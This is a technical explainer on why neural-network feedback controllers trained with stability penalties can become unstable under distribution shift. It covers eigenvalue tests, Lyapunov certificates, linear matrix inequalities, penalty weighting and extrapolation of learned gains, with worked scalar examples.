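# Why controllers trained with stability penalties become unstable under distribution shift, and how stability can be guaranteed

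## Feedback gains, closed-loop stability and the certificates that prove it

A feedback controller measures the state of a physical system and uses the measurement to compute the next push, torque or voltage to apply. Thermostats, aircraft autopilots and the balance systems of walking robots all work this way. Designers first want a controller to provide stability, meaning that after a disturbance the system settles back to its intended state instead of swinging further away from it. Control theory has had a mathematical test for stability since the 1890s.

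Engineers now also train neural networks as controllers, because a network can represent complicated control laws and takes very little time to evaluate. Stability then has to come from training, and a common approach is to add a penalty for unstable behaviour to the training loss. But the penalty acts only on the training examples. Under distribution shift, meaning any relevant difference between training and operation, the same network can produce a control law that drives the system away from its equilibrium. Understanding why this happens and what could rule it out requires two tools from control theory: an eigenvalue test and the Lyapunov function.

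### Plant, gain and closed loop

Control engineers call the system under control the plant. In the simulations of Lippi (2026), in *Learning Changes the World and Then What Was Learned has Changed*, the plant is an oscillator with a spring that stiffens as it bends, a stand-in for the joint of a wearable robot. The state $x$ is the list of numbers that, together with the input, fixes how the plant moves next. For a joint this is usually its angle and its angular velocity. The input $u$ is the quantity that the controller can set, such as a motor torque. Close to an equilibrium, which one places at $x = 0$ by convention, many plants follow a linear law to a good approximation:

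$$x' = Ax + Bu$$

A linear plant follows $x' = Ax + Bu$, where $x'$ is the rate of change of the state $x$, the matrix $A$ describes how the state changes without input, and $B$ describes how the input $u$ affects it. The simplest controller sets $u = Kx$, where the constant matrix $K$ is called the gain. Substituting this input into the plant equation gives the closed loop, $x' = (A + BK)x$, so whether deviations die out depends only on the matrix $A + BK$.

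With one state and one input all of this fits on a line. The plant is $x' = ax + bu$, the controller is $u = kx$, and the closed loop $x' = (a + bk)x$ has the solution

$$x(t) = x(0)\exp((a + bk)t)$$

When $a = 0.5$ and $b = 1$, the plant is unstable without control, and deviations grow as $\exp(0.5t)$. The gain $k = -1$ makes $a + bk = -0.5$, so a deviation decays as $\exp(-0.5t)$ and less than one per cent of it remains after ten units of time. If $a$ is instead $1.5$ and the gain is unchanged, $a + bk = 0.5$. The deviation then grows as $\exp(0.5t)$ and reaches about 148 times its original size over the same period. Stability therefore depends on both the plant and the gain, and can't be determined from the gain alone.

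With several states, stability depends on the eigenvalues of $A + BK$ instead of the single number $a + bk$. Each eigenvalue $\lambda$ contributes a motion proportional to $\exp(\lambda t)$. Complex eigenvalues make the motion oscillate, but only the real part determines whether it grows or decays. The loop is therefore stable exactly when every eigenvalue of $A + BK$ has a negative real part. *LMI-Net* (Tang, Goertzen and Azizan, 2026) applies this test to learned controllers and counts a loop as unstable if at least one eigenvalue has a positive real part. For models that advance in discrete time steps, the eigenvalues must instead lie inside the unit circle.

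The test can be applied to the inverted pendulum in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026), a 0.15 kg mass on a 0.5 m rod with a little friction. Near upright, gravity tips it with a torque of about 0.74 newton metres per radian of lean. Linearising the paper's equation gives eigenvalues of roughly 3.3 and −6.0 per second without control, so a small lean doubles about every fifth of a second. Suppose a controller applies an opposing torque of 1 newton metre per radian of lean, plus 0.1 for each radian per second of speed. The eigenvalues move to about −2.4 and −2.9, and the pendulum returns upright. If the gain on lean drops to 0.5, which is too low to overcome gravity, one eigenvalue is about +1.0 and the pendulum still falls, but more slowly than without control.

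### Lyapunov functions and the sets they certify

The eigenvalue test is exact, but it covers one linear plant at a time. It does not bound the effect of disturbances or show how far from equilibrium the linear law can be trusted. Lyapunov's method, which dates from about 1890, addresses both. A Lyapunov function $V$ is zero at the equilibrium, positive everywhere else, and falls along every trajectory of the closed loop. The energy of a pendulum with friction behaves much like this. The method is attractive because one can check at each point that $V$ falls, without solving the equations of motion.

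For linear loops a quadratic function is enough: $V(x) = x^{\mathsf T}Px$, where $P$ is a positive-definite matrix, meaning that $V$ is positive for every nonzero $x$. Write $A_c = A + BK$. Differentiating $V$ along a trajectory gives

$$V' = x^{\mathsf T}(A_c^{\mathsf T}P + PA_c)x$$

so $V$ falls everywhere if the matrix in the brackets is negative definite. In the scalar example $V = x^2$ gives $V' = 2(a + bk)x^2$, and the condition is the old one again. Boyd, El Ghaoui and colleagues (1994), in *Linear Matrix Inequalities in System and Control Theory*, recount that Lyapunov proved the equivalence in both directions: a linear system is stable if and only if such a $P$ exists. He also showed how to find one. Pick any positive-definite matrix $R$ and solve the linear equations $A_c^{\mathsf T}P + PA_c = -R$; for a stable system, the solution is sure to be positive definite. A matrix or function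 of this kind is called a certificate, because anyone can check it without repeating the search that produced it.

One often wants a rate as well. Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020), in *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, require $V' \le -\alpha V$ for some positive $\alpha$, which makes $V$ shrink at least as fast as $\exp(-\alpha t)$. The state itself then obeys

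$$\|x(t)\| \le \sqrt{\kappa}\,\exp(-\alpha t/2)\,\|x(0)\|$$

where $\kappa$ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of $P$. The factor $\sqrt{\kappa}$ matters in practice. It can be well above one, so a perfectly stable loop may swing outwards for a while before it settles.

For nonlinear plants, stability usually holds only from some starting states, and the set of those states is called the region of attraction. For example, under $x' = -x + x^3$, the state returns to zero if it starts between −1 and 1, and grows without bound if it starts outside that range. The function $V = x^2$ has derivative $V' = -2x^2(1 - x^2)$, which is negative for nonzero $x$ between −1 and 1 and positive outside. The linear approximation $x' = -x$ misses this boundary because its state returns to zero from every start.

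Ledesma Martin and Pauli certify regions of attraction with sets of the form $V(x) < c$. They prove that $V$ falls throughout a box around the equilibrium, then choose $c$ below the lowest value of $V$ at any point outside the box that a trajectory could reach from inside it in one step. The resulting set is invariant, meaning that a trajectory that starts inside it cannot leave, because $V$ would have to rise on the way out.

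Invariance is also the property to prove when disturbances never stop, because the state may then never settle at zero. With a disturbance $w$ between −1 and 1, the scalar loop becomes $x' = -0.5x + w$. At $x = 2$ the rate of change is $-1 + w$, which is never positive, and at $x = -2$ it is $1 + w$, which is never negative. A state inside the interval from −2 to 2 therefore stays there. In several dimensions the interval becomes an ellipsoid, $x^{\mathsf T}Px \le 1$. Tang and colleagues call the ellipsoid invariant if $V$ does not rise at any state on or outside its surface, for any admissible disturbance. This condition is slightly stronger than invariance requires, but it is easier to express algebraically.

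### Finding a gain and its certificate together

So far the gain was fixed and only the certificate was unknown. A designer usually needs both, and then the condition $(A + BK)^{\mathsf T}P + P(A + BK) < 0$ is awkward, because it contains the product $PBK$ of two unknowns. (For matrices, "$< 0$" means negative definite.) Boyd and colleagues remove the product in two moves. Multiplying on the left and right by $Q = P^{-1}$ gives

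$$Q(A + BK)^{\mathsf T} + (A + BK)Q < 0$$

in which $K$ now appears only in the combination $KQ$. Naming that combination $Y$ turns the condition into

$$AQ + QA^{\mathsf T} + BY + Y^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T} < 0, \qquad Q > 0$$

This is linear in the unknowns $Q$ and $Y$, and is therefore a linear matrix inequality (LMI), which requires, up to a change of sign, that a matrix depending linearly on the unknowns has no negative eigenvalue. Its solutions form a convex set, so a numerical solver cannot get stuck at a local optimum that is not global. The solution gives the gain $K = YQ^{-1}$ and the certificate $P = Q^{-1}$. For a linear plant with constant matrices, a stabilising gain exists if and only if the inequality has a solution.

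If a disturbance enters through a matrix $B_w$, with $w^{\mathsf T}w \le 1$, the same substitution gives a condition for a gain and an invariant ellipsoid at once:

$$AQ + QA^{\mathsf T} + BY + Y^{\mathsf T}B^{\mathsf T} + \alpha Q + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}B_wB_w^{\mathsf T} \le 0$$

Combining the bound on $w$ and the restriction to states outside the ellipsoid into one inequality introduces the positive number $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ multiplies $Q$, the condition is an LMI only when $\alpha$ is fixed. Tang and colleagues write the inequality in an equivalent block form and set $\alpha$ to 0.1.

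This condition is sufficient for a stable loop but not necessary. If a pair $(Q, Y)$ satisfies it, every eigenvalue of $A + BK$ has a real part of at most $-\alpha/2$. In the scalar example with $a = 0.5$, $b = 1$, $k = -1$, a disturbance of size at most 1 and $\alpha = 0.1$, the condition reduces to $-0.9q + 10 \le 0$, where $q$ is the scalar version of $Q$ and the certified interval runs from $-\sqrt{q}$ to $\sqrt{q}$. So $q = 12$ passes. The value $q = 6.25$ fails, although its interval, from −2.5 to 2.5, is invariant. The value $q = 1$ also fails, and its interval, from −1 to 1, is not invariant because a disturbance can push the state out of it. The loop is stable in all three cases, since the gain is $-1$ and the deviation decays as $\exp(-0.5t)$ once the disturbance stops.

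In practice, far more controllers fail the certificate than destabilize the loop. When Tang and colleagues trained a network with a penalty to output $Q$ and $Y$, its outputs violated the condition on 46.6% of the training plants, but only 3.2% of the closed loops were unstable. A study that reports only the violation rate therefore leaves open how many of its controllers would be unstable. Violations still matter, because the network's output does not prove stability for those plants.

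### Neural controllers and three kinds of shift

Learned controllers come in two common forms. In one, a network maps states to inputs, $u = \pi(x)$, and replaces the matrix $K$ in the loop. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use controllers of this type, small networks with 177 adjustable parameters. Such a controller has no single gain. Its slope at the equilibrium acts as $K$ for small deviations, but the slope may be quite different further out, so its designers need a Lyapunov function that covers a whole region.

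In the other form, a network maps the parameters of a plant to a gain for that plant. The network in *LMI-Net* takes seven numbers that describe $A$, $B$ and $B_w$ for a plant with two states and one input, and returns the five numbers that make up $Q$ and $Y$. These give the gain $K = YQ^{-1}$, so the controller that runs in the loop is an ordinary linear one. The reason to train such a network is speed. In tests by Tang and colleagues, a standard solver took about 4.3 milliseconds per plant, and the plain network took about 0.003 milliseconds.

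Operation can differ from training in the plant's parameters, the states the loop visits, or the disturbances, and papers classify these changes in different ways. In *RobustRLlib*, a benchmark of methods for making reinforcement learning robust, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) group altered physical parameters and external forces under "dynamics shift". In *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026) treat a change in the dynamics as a source of shift, but a change in the visited states as an effect that can appear even when the environment is unchanged. Separating all three is useful for studying stability because each affects the closed loop differently.

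A shift in plant parameters changes $A$ or $B$, which directly moves the eigenvalues of $A + BK$. The step from $a = 0.5$ to $a = 1.5$ was one such shift. Tang and colleagues include another in their tests. Their training plants have eigenvalues with random signs and magnitudes between 0.1 and 1.0. In the shifted set, the magnitudes run from 0.3 to 1.5, and every plant has an unstable eigenvalue.

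A shift in the states a system visits does not change the plant's dynamics. If the plant and controller are both linear, the shift does not affect stability either, because the same matrix governs the motion everywhere. It can affect stability when the controller is a neural network that maps states to inputs, or when the plant is nonlinear. Such a shift is hard to avoid because the controller helps determine which states the system visits. Lippi describes how this typically happens. A conventional controller keeps the plant steady while engineers collect the training data. The network is then added to the loop, and its actions shift the distribution of states away from the one it was trained on.

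A shift in disturbances means larger or different outside forces. With a fixed linear gain, these cannot make a stable loop unstable, because $w$ does not enter $A + BK$, but larger forces do widen the range of states the loop can reach. In the scalar loop, tripling the bound on $w$ widens the invariant interval from ±2 to ±6. On a nonlinear plant, the wider excursions may carry the state out of the region of attraction. When a network computes the gain, an unfamiliar disturbance can also change the gain, and therefore the eigenvalues, because $B_w$ is one of the network's inputs.

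Good behaviour under one of these shifts is weak evidence of good behaviour under the others. Chen and colleagues tested 17 robust learning algorithms in 273 perturbation settings and found that the kind of shift a method was designed for did not reliably predict where it performed well. They compared general performance and did not test closed-loop stability, so the result applies to stability only by analogy.

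A designer can impose a stability condition on either form of network as a soft or a hard constraint. A soft constraint is a penalty in the training loss that discourages violations but does not rule them out. A hard constraint holds for any weights because the form of the controller or its last layer enforces it. For example, Donti and colleagues project a network's raw output onto the set of control inputs that make $V$ fall fast enough.

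## What a stability penalty asks of a network in training

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, and a stability penalty raises the loss when a stability condition fails on a training example. The form of the penalty determines which failures remain in the trained network when removing them would raise another part of the loss.

### The Lyapunov risk

Ledesma Martin and Pauli train a controller $\pi$ and a Lyapunov function $V$ together, for plants that advance in discrete time steps. Write $x^+$ for the state one step after $x$. Their loss at a sampled state, which they call the Lyapunov risk, is then

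$$\beta\max(0,\ \rho\min(\|x\|,\kappa) - V(x)) + \max(0,\ V(x^+) - V(x) + \delta)$$

The part with $\delta$ is zero only when $V$ falls by at least the margin $\delta$ in the step, so that $V(x^+) - V(x) \le -\delta$. Otherwise it equals the shortfall. A function of the form $\max(0, \cdot)$ is called a hinge. It is flat where the condition holds and rises in a straight line where the condition fails. The slope is zero where the function is flat, so a state that already meets the condition has no further influence on the weights through this part of the penalty.

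The $\beta$ term does the same for positivity by penalising any $V(x)$ below $\rho\|x\|$, up to a cap of $\rho\kappa$. This discourages Lyapunov functions that are nearly flat around the equilibrium. Some network designs make $V$ positive for any weights, so their loss reduces to the decrease term.

A low Lyapunov risk is hard to reach from random initial weights. Ledesma Martin and Pauli report that training the controller and $V$ together from such weights often fails to converge, since a random controller may make the loop unstable. They therefore first train the controller to copy a linear quadratic regulator, a classical gain computed for the linearised plant. They then fit $V$ to that controller before training the two together.

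### The eigenvalue penalty

For the network of Tang and colleagues, write $\xi$ for a plant's parameters, $y$ for the entries of $Q$ and $Y$ that the network returns, and $F(y;\xi)$ for the symmetric matrix that their LMI requires to have no negative eigenvalue. Over $N$ training plants the loss is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[c(y_i) - \beta\,\lambda_{\min}(F(y_i;\xi_i))\right]$$

Here $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue, so a violation makes it negative and raises the loss. The cost $c$ is $\log\det Q$, which favours a small invariant ellipsoid, and the weight $\beta$ is 100.

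This penalty has no hinge, so increasing the smallest eigenvalue keeps lowering the loss after the condition is met. A wide margin on easy plants can therefore offset a violation on a hard one. Suppose one network has a smallest eigenvalue of 0.02 on each of ten plants, and another has 0.09 on nine plants and −0.3 on the tenth. The averages are 0.02 and 0.051. If the rest of the loss is equal, the network that fails on one plant has the lower loss, by 3.1. A hinge with the same weight would add 3 to that network's loss and nothing to the other's.

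The block form that Tang and colleagues use limits how much the margins on some plants can offset violations on others. One diagonal entry of $F$ equals $\alpha = 0.1$, and the smallest eigenvalue of a symmetric matrix cannot exceed any of its diagonal entries. No plant can therefore contribute a margin above 0.1, while a violation can be of any size. Offsetting a large violation takes the margins of many plants, but small violations on a minority of plants can still be offset by the margins on the rest.

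### How heavy the penalty must be

Even with a hinge and a single plant, the minimum of the loss can be an unstable loop. In the scalar example with $a = b = 1$, the closed loop $x' = (1 + k)x$ is stable when $k$ is below −1. Let the cost be $k^2/2$, which stands for control effort, and let a squared hinge ask for a margin of 0.1:

$$\frac{k^2}{2} + \frac{\beta}{2}\max(0,\ 1.1 + k)^2$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $k + \beta(1.1 + k) = 0$, and hence

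$$k = -\frac{1.1\,\beta}{1 + \beta}$$

| Weight $\beta$ | Gain $k$ | Growth rate $1 + k$ | Closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.550 | 0.450 | unstable |
| 5 | −0.917 | 0.083 | unstable |
| 10 | −1.000 | 0 | deviations neither grow nor decay |
| 20 | −1.048 | −0.048 | stable |
| 100 | −1.089 | −0.089 | stable |

The loop is stable only if $\beta$ exceeds 10. Below that, even the optimal gain leaves the loop unstable, because the effort saved by allowing slight instability outweighs the added penalty. No finite weight achieves the full margin of 0.1. With no margin, the solution becomes $k = -\beta/(1 + \beta)$, which is above −1 for every finite weight, so the loop is always unstable.

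For a general unstable plant with $b = 1$ and a margin of $m$, the same calculation shows that $\beta$ must exceed $a/m$, so at a given margin, more unstable plants need a larger weight. With $m = 0.1$ and $\beta = 12$, the optimum stabilises the plant with $a = 1$ but leaves the one with $a = 1.5$ growing at a rate of about 0.02. A weight tuned on mildly unstable plants may therefore be too small for more unstable ones, even when the network can choose the best gain for each plant separately.

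The shape of the hinge also matters. If the penalty is $\beta\max(0, 1.1 + k)$, without the square, any $\beta$ above 1 stabilises the plant with $a = 1$, and any $\beta$ of at least 1.1 achieves the full margin. The slope of the unsquared hinge stays constant until the condition holds, whereas the slope of the squared hinge shrinks with the violation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the unsquared form. A network gets only part of this advantage, because it uses the same weights for all samples, and a change that reduces the violation at one state can increase it at another.

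A third option is a logarithmic barrier, which grows without bound as the margin shrinks to zero, so no improvement in control performance can offset crossing the boundary at a sample. However, Wu and Drgoňa (2026) point out in *Topological Feasibility Guarantees for Differentiable Predictive Control* that training with a barrier is numerically brittle when the controller starts outside the permitted set. They therefore train with hinge-like penalties first and enforce the condition more strictly in a second stage.

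A very large weight can also make the controller worse at its task. Cheng, Tang and Yang (2025), in *Safe and Stable Control via Lyapunov-Guided Diffusion Models*, varied the weight in a simulated landing task. Their method generates many candidate control sequences by gradually removing noise from random ones, and scores them partly with a squared hinge on the decrease of $V$. With a weight of 2 on the hinge, only 35% of the test runs stayed within the safe set. A weight of 10 brought the aircraft closest to its target, with a final distance of 0.06. With a weight of 100, every run was safe, but the final distance doubled to 0.12. The penalty here guides the choice of controls rather than the training of a controller network, so the experiment illustrates the trade-off but does not show which weight is best for other methods.

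### What a low loss can hide

If the hinge loss reaches zero, the condition holds at every training sample. In practice the loss often settles slightly above zero, and its average doesn't reveal how large the worst violation is. An average of 0.001 over a thousand states may mean that every state violates the condition by 0.001, or that a single state violates it by 1. The controller can fail badly at that single state even though the training loss is low.

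The choice of samples can give rare failures more weight in the loss. *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems* (Cirrincione and Fagiolini, 2026) adds learned corrections to a standard controller for robot arms. Half of the weight in its Lyapunov loss goes to states from earlier operation, a third to states drawn evenly from the whole permitted region, and a sixth to states where a short search finds large violations. The loss is still an average, but the worst states now make up a fixed share of it.

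The decrease condition becomes weak near the equilibrium because the change in $V$ tends to zero there. For example, with $V = x^2$ and a stable loop $x^+ = 0.9x$, $V$ changes by $-0.19x^2$ in one step. With a margin of $\delta = 0.001$, the hinge penalises this stable loop whenever $x$ is within about 0.07 of the equilibrium. With $\delta = 0$, the hinge barely penalises unstable loops near the equilibrium. The unstable loop $x^+ = 1.1x$ has a penalty of 0.21 at $x = 1$ but only 0.000021 at $x = 0.01$. A network can therefore have a destabilising slope at the equilibrium that adds almost nothing to the loss.

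The same difficulty arises in verification. Ledesma Martin and Pauli leave a small neighbourhood of the equilibrium out of their formal check because a strict decrease is numerically hard to confirm there. Under further conditions, they can then establish practical stability, meaning that the state ends up near the equilibrium and stays there but need not converge to it.

*Learning Safety-Compatible Observers for Unknown Systems* (Bae, Roh and Choi, 2025) points out that the size of a violation also depends on the units of $V$. Dividing $V$ by 100 changes neither the controller nor the states at which $V$ rises, but it makes every violation of the undamped condition $V(x^+) < V(x)$ a hundred times smaller. The positivity term in the Lyapunov risk is there partly to stop training from lowering the penalty by shrinking $V$. Matrix inequalities can be rescaled in a similar way when there is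 no disturbance term. Multiplying $Q$ and $Y$ by ten multiplies the smallest eigenvalue by ten but leaves the gain $K = YQ^{-1}$ unchanged. A penalty of 0.01 therefore has no fixed physical meaning, and one cannot compare penalties between networks whose Lyapunov functions have different scales.

The loss is computed only at sampled states, but we can still draw conclusions about the states between them if the condition changes slowly from state to state. Wu and Drgoňa show this for a condition that keeps the state in a safe set, and the same argument applies to the decrease of $V$. Suppose the condition holds at a sample with margin $r$, and the margin changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then the condition holds everywhere within a distance $r/L$ of the sample. The margin $\delta$ in the Lyapunov risk therefore has a second purpose, because it ensures that the condition holds within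 a distance $\delta/L$ of every sample with zero loss. With $\delta = 0$, zero loss may guarantee the condition only at the sample itself.

Such balls are usually small. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $L = 10$, the radius is 0.01, and covering a square with sides of length 2 takes at least 13,000 discs of that size. Covering the equivalent region for a plant with four states takes at least about 320 million balls. The constant $L$ also contains the product of the plant's sensitivity to its input and the controller's sensitivity to the state, so a network whose output changes sharply with the state has a larger $L$ and smaller balls.

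Wu and Drgoňa prove that finitely many balls can cover the safe states that the loop can reach, if the condition holds with a positive margin at the samples. They describe this as an existence result. It does not give a sample count before training, because the margins and $L$ depend on the trained network and change when it is retrained on more samples.

### Bounds from finite samples

Other theoretical results bound the share of cases that fail, rather than covering every state. Boffi, Tu and colleagues proved an early result of this kind in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data* (2020). Suppose a function $V$ with $k$ effective parameters satisfies the decrease condition with a positive margin along $n$ sampled trajectories. Then the probability that a new trajectory from the same distribution violates the condition is at most on the order of $k/n$, up to logarithmic factors.

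Cheng and colleagues derive a similar rate for deep networks and argue that one cannot, in general, learn a function that decreases everywhere from a finite sample. With $m$ samples, one can only shrink the volume of the region where it fails, roughly in proportion to $1/m$. This is compatible with the covering argument of Wu and Drgoňa, which assumes a bound on $L$ and a dense enough set of samples. Without such a bound, the function can fail to decrease in any gap between samples.

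Whether a small failing region is harmless is a separate matter. Cheng and colleagues show that, under smoothness assumptions and for a single connected region of volume below $\varepsilon$, trajectories satisfy

$$V(x(t)) \le \exp(-\lambda_1 t)\,V(x(0)) + M\varepsilon^{1/n}$$

where $n$ is now the number of states and $\lambda_1$ and $M$ are positive constants. The state thus approaches a neighbourhood of the equilibrium instead of the equilibrium itself. The root makes this guarantee weak for large plants. If $\varepsilon = 0.01$, then $\varepsilon^{1/n}$ is 0.1 for two states but 0.75 for sixteen, the number in the F-16 aircraft model that they test. Bringing it down to 0.1 for sixteen states would require a volume of $10^{-16}$.

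Cirrincione and Fagiolini aim at the worst violation in a region instead of the share of states that fail. For $N$ samples drawn evenly from a region with $d$ dimensions, their bound has the form

$$\text{worst violation} \le \hat{\ell} + C\left(\frac{\log(1/\eta)}{N}\right)^{1/(d+2)}$$

where $\eta$ is the permitted chance that the bound fails and $C$ depends on the region and on how fast the violation can change. They define $\hat{\ell}$ as the mean violation over the samples, which cannot be right. As $N$ grows the last term disappears, and the worst violation would then be no larger than the average one, which is false whenever the violation varies over the region. The argument works if $\hat{\ell}$ is the largest sampled violation, and the paper does use the maximum in a closely related result.

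The corrected bound still weakens quickly as the dimension $d$ grows. Halving its last term takes $2^{d+2}$ times as many samples, or 16 times as many in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the rate vacuous above ten dimensions, and the larger of their two simulated arms has a 35-dimensional state.

None of these bounds covers distribution shift. The failure-rate results assume that new cases come from the training distribution, and the worst-case bounds apply only inside the sampled region. All of them also assume a fixed plant. The hinge contains $x^+$, which training computes with the training plant, so a sample with zero loss can violate the stability condition on a different plant.

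### The case for penalties

Inside the training range, penalties can work very well. Xie, Krupa and Bemporad (2026), in *Learning practically stabilizing output-feedback nonlinear controllers*, trained a small recurrent network to replace a predictive controller and its state estimator on a simulated chemical reactor. Their loss combines the imitation error with a hinge penalty weighted by 10,000. The penalty allows $V$ to rise for a single step as long as its weighted sum over two steps falls. Training took 32 minutes on 100 recorded trajectories, and the network computed each input in about 0.06 milliseconds, compared with 193 milliseconds for the original controller.

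Xie and colleagues then ran 150,000 new simulations and found no violation of either the decrease condition or the limits on temperature and concentration. They conclude with 99.9999% confidence that each kind of violation has a probability of at most one in 10,000 per run. That is good evidence for many engineering purposes. The bound applies to starting states and measurement noise from the distribution they tested, on a reactor with the same parameters.

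Another experiment tested whether the penalties help, using a deliberately short-sighted original controller. The original controller, a network trained by imitation alone and a network trained with the penalties all succeeded from 1,208 of 2,000 starting states. Only the network trained with the penalties succeeded from another 101, and all three failed from the remaining 691. The imitation-only network lacked both the Lyapunov term and a second penalty that encourages the correct resting point, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the Lyapunov term.

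Penalties also apply widely, since they require only a condition whose violation one can compute and differentiate. They add no computation after training. The reactor network receives one measured output instead of the full state and has an internal memory, so it is a poor fit for the matrix inequalities of the linear case. Methods that provide guarantees often train with a penalty too. Ledesma Martin and Pauli use the Lyapunov risk to find a candidate and then verify it, and Tang and colleagues keep the eigenvalue penalty in the loss of the network whose last layer enforces the inequality.

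## How a change in the plant turns a learned gain into a destabilising one

A gain may stabilise the training plant by only a small margin. The 0.15 kg inverted pendulum of Ledesma Martin and Pauli stays upright when the controller applies a restoring torque of 1 newton metre per radian of lean. But the tipping torque from gravity grows with the mass, and above about 0.20 kg the pendulum falls under the same controller.

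Penalty training tends to leave thin margins like this one, because the rest of the loss usually penalises control effort. In the scalar example with $a = b = 1$, a penalty weight of 100 led to the gain $k = -1.089$, which no longer stabilises the plant if $a$ rises above 1.089 or $b$ drops below 0.92. A linear quadratic regulator is less fragile. Its gain on an unstable scalar plant always satisfies $bk \le -2a$, so the loop stays stable at least until $a$ doubles or $b$ halves.

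If the network does not receive the plant's parameters as inputs, its control law stays the same when the plant changes. If it does, it can output a new gain, but the training loss does not ensure that this gain stabilises a plant outside the training set.

### Weak and reversed inputs

For the plant $x' = ax + bu$ with $a > 0$, the feedback $u = kx$ is stabilising when $bk < -a$. The gain $k$ must therefore be larger than $a/|b|$ in size and opposite to $b$ in sign. The required size grows without limit as $b$ approaches zero, and the required sign flips when $b$ changes sign. At $b = 0$ the input has no effect, so no gain can stabilise the plant. With $a = 1$, for example, a plant with $b = 0.05$ needs a gain below −20, and a plant with $b = -0.05$ needs one above 20.

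Over any bounded range of plants, the gains that a trained network returns have some largest size $M$, so the network must fail wherever $|b|$ is below $a/M$. Suppose $b$ follows a standard normal distribution and $M = 10$. The network then fails on at least 8% of plants at $a = 1$, and on at least 12% at $a = 1.5$. A shift towards more unstable plants raises the failure rate even if the network picks the best gain it can for every plant. These percentages are calculated from the scalar model, not measured, and failures in a real network may have other causes.

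The change of sign is a separate difficulty because a network's output usually varies smoothly with its inputs. If the gain is $k = -Lb$ near $b = 0$, then $bk = -Lb^2$, and the loop is stable only when $|b| > \sqrt{a/L}$. When $a = 1$, the slope $L$ must be at least 100 for this gain to stabilise every plant with $|b| > 0.1$.

A penalty widens the failing band further. With the same loss as before, control effort $k^2/2$ plus a squared hinge of weight $\beta$ and margin $m$, the optimal gain for each plant gives the closed loop a growth rate of

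$$a + bk = \frac{a - \beta m b^2}{1 + \beta b^2}$$

The loop is stable only if $\beta$ exceeds $a/(mb^2)$, so halving $b$ quadruples the weight needed. With $\beta = 100$ and $m = 0.1$, the optimum leaves every plant with $|b|$ below 0.32 unstable at $a = 1$, which is 25% of plants under the normal distribution. At $a = 1.5$ the share is 30%. These plants are left unstable because the effort needed to stabilise them outweighs the penalty for instability, not because the gain is limited. The optimal gain never exceeds 5.5 in size at $a = 1$, and it shrinks back to zero as $b$ does.

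With several states, the corresponding plants are those with an unstable motion that the inputs barely affect.

### Too much gain

Real controllers act at intervals and with delays, and both put an upper limit on the gain, so making the gain very large is not a reliable remedy. A very large gain of the right sign is always safe in the continuous scalar model because that model includes neither effect.

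For a plant that advances in steps, $x^+ = ax + bu$, the loop with gain $k$ is stable only if $a + bk$ lies between −1 and 1. With $a = 1.2$ and $b = 1$, the gain must lie between −2.2 and −0.2. A gain of −1 gives $a + bk = 0.2$, well inside the stable range. If $b$ triples, because the load is lighter or the motor stronger, the same gain gives $a + bk = -1.8$, and the state changes sign and grows by 80% in magnitude at every step.

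This two-sided band limits how wide a range of plants one gain can serve. For $a$ above 1, a single gain can stabilise every $b$ between $b_1$ and $b_2$ only if

$$\frac{b_2}{b_1} < \frac{a + 1}{a - 1}$$

The permitted ratio is 11 at $a = 1.2$, 5 at $a = 1.5$ and 3 at $a = 2$.

A delay has a similar effect. *Exponential decay for negative feedback loop with distributed delay* (2020) gives the thresholds for the loop $x'(t) = -x(t - \tau)$. Up to $\tau = 1/e$, the state can return to zero without overshooting. Between $1/e$ and $\pi/2$ it oscillates but the oscillations die out, and above $\pi/2$ the loop is unstable. Rescaling time extends this to any feedback strength $g$ and delay $T$, so the loop $x'(t) = -g\,x(t - T)$ is stable only if $gT$ is below $\pi/2$. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, $g$ must stay below 15.7 per second.

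If the plant is itself unstable, so that $x'(t) = ax(t) - g\,x(t - T)$, the range of stabilising gains narrows from both ends as $a$ rises, because $g$ must exceed $a$ and its upper limit falls. With the same delay and $a = 5$ per second, $g$ must lie between 5 and about 12.7. At $a = 10$, no constant gain stabilises the plant. A designer therefore cannot handle uncertainty about the plant just by training the network to use a higher gain.

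### What a network does outside its training range

When a plant's parameters leave the training range, the network still outputs a gain, which depends largely on the network's architecture. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies networks of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. It proves that the output of a very wide two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line along every direction away from the origin. In the paper's experiments with ordinary networks, this happened almost immediately outside the training data.

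Networks with other units extrapolate differently. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to fit $x^2$ between −3 and 3. Outside that range, the ReLU network continued in a roughly straight line. The sigmoid network, whose units have bounded outputs, levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, above the value of 9 that $x^2$ takes at the edge of the training range. The GELU network, whose units are a smooth relative of ReLU, grew in both directions but far too slowly, returning about 1,100 at $x = 200$ instead of 40,000.

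*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (2023) found instead that predictions often drift towards a constant as inputs move further from the training data, and that this constant is close to the best prediction one can make without seeing the input. Rocha and colleagues attribute the difference between the two findings to the type of network. Predictions typically drift to a constant in networks with many inputs, normalisation layers or bounded outputs, but tend to grow without bound in small regression networks without these features. A small network that outputs gains directly would usually be in the second group.

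None of these behaviours has any reason to follow the stabilising set. Suppose a network has learned a linear quadratic regulator perfectly for plants with $a = 1$ and $b$ between 1 and 2. If the regulator weights state and input equally, its gain is

$$k = -\frac{1 + \sqrt{1 + b^2}}{b}$$

which runs from −2.41 at $b = 1$ to −1.62 at $b = 2$. The formula itself stabilises the plant for every nonzero $b$. The range over which the network does so depends on how it extrapolates:

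| Gain outside the training range | Values of $b$ with a stable loop |
|---|---|
| Continues in a straight line | 0.27 to 6.0 |
| Keeps its value at the edge of the range | above 0.41 |
| Equals the average training gain, −1.92 | above 0.52 |

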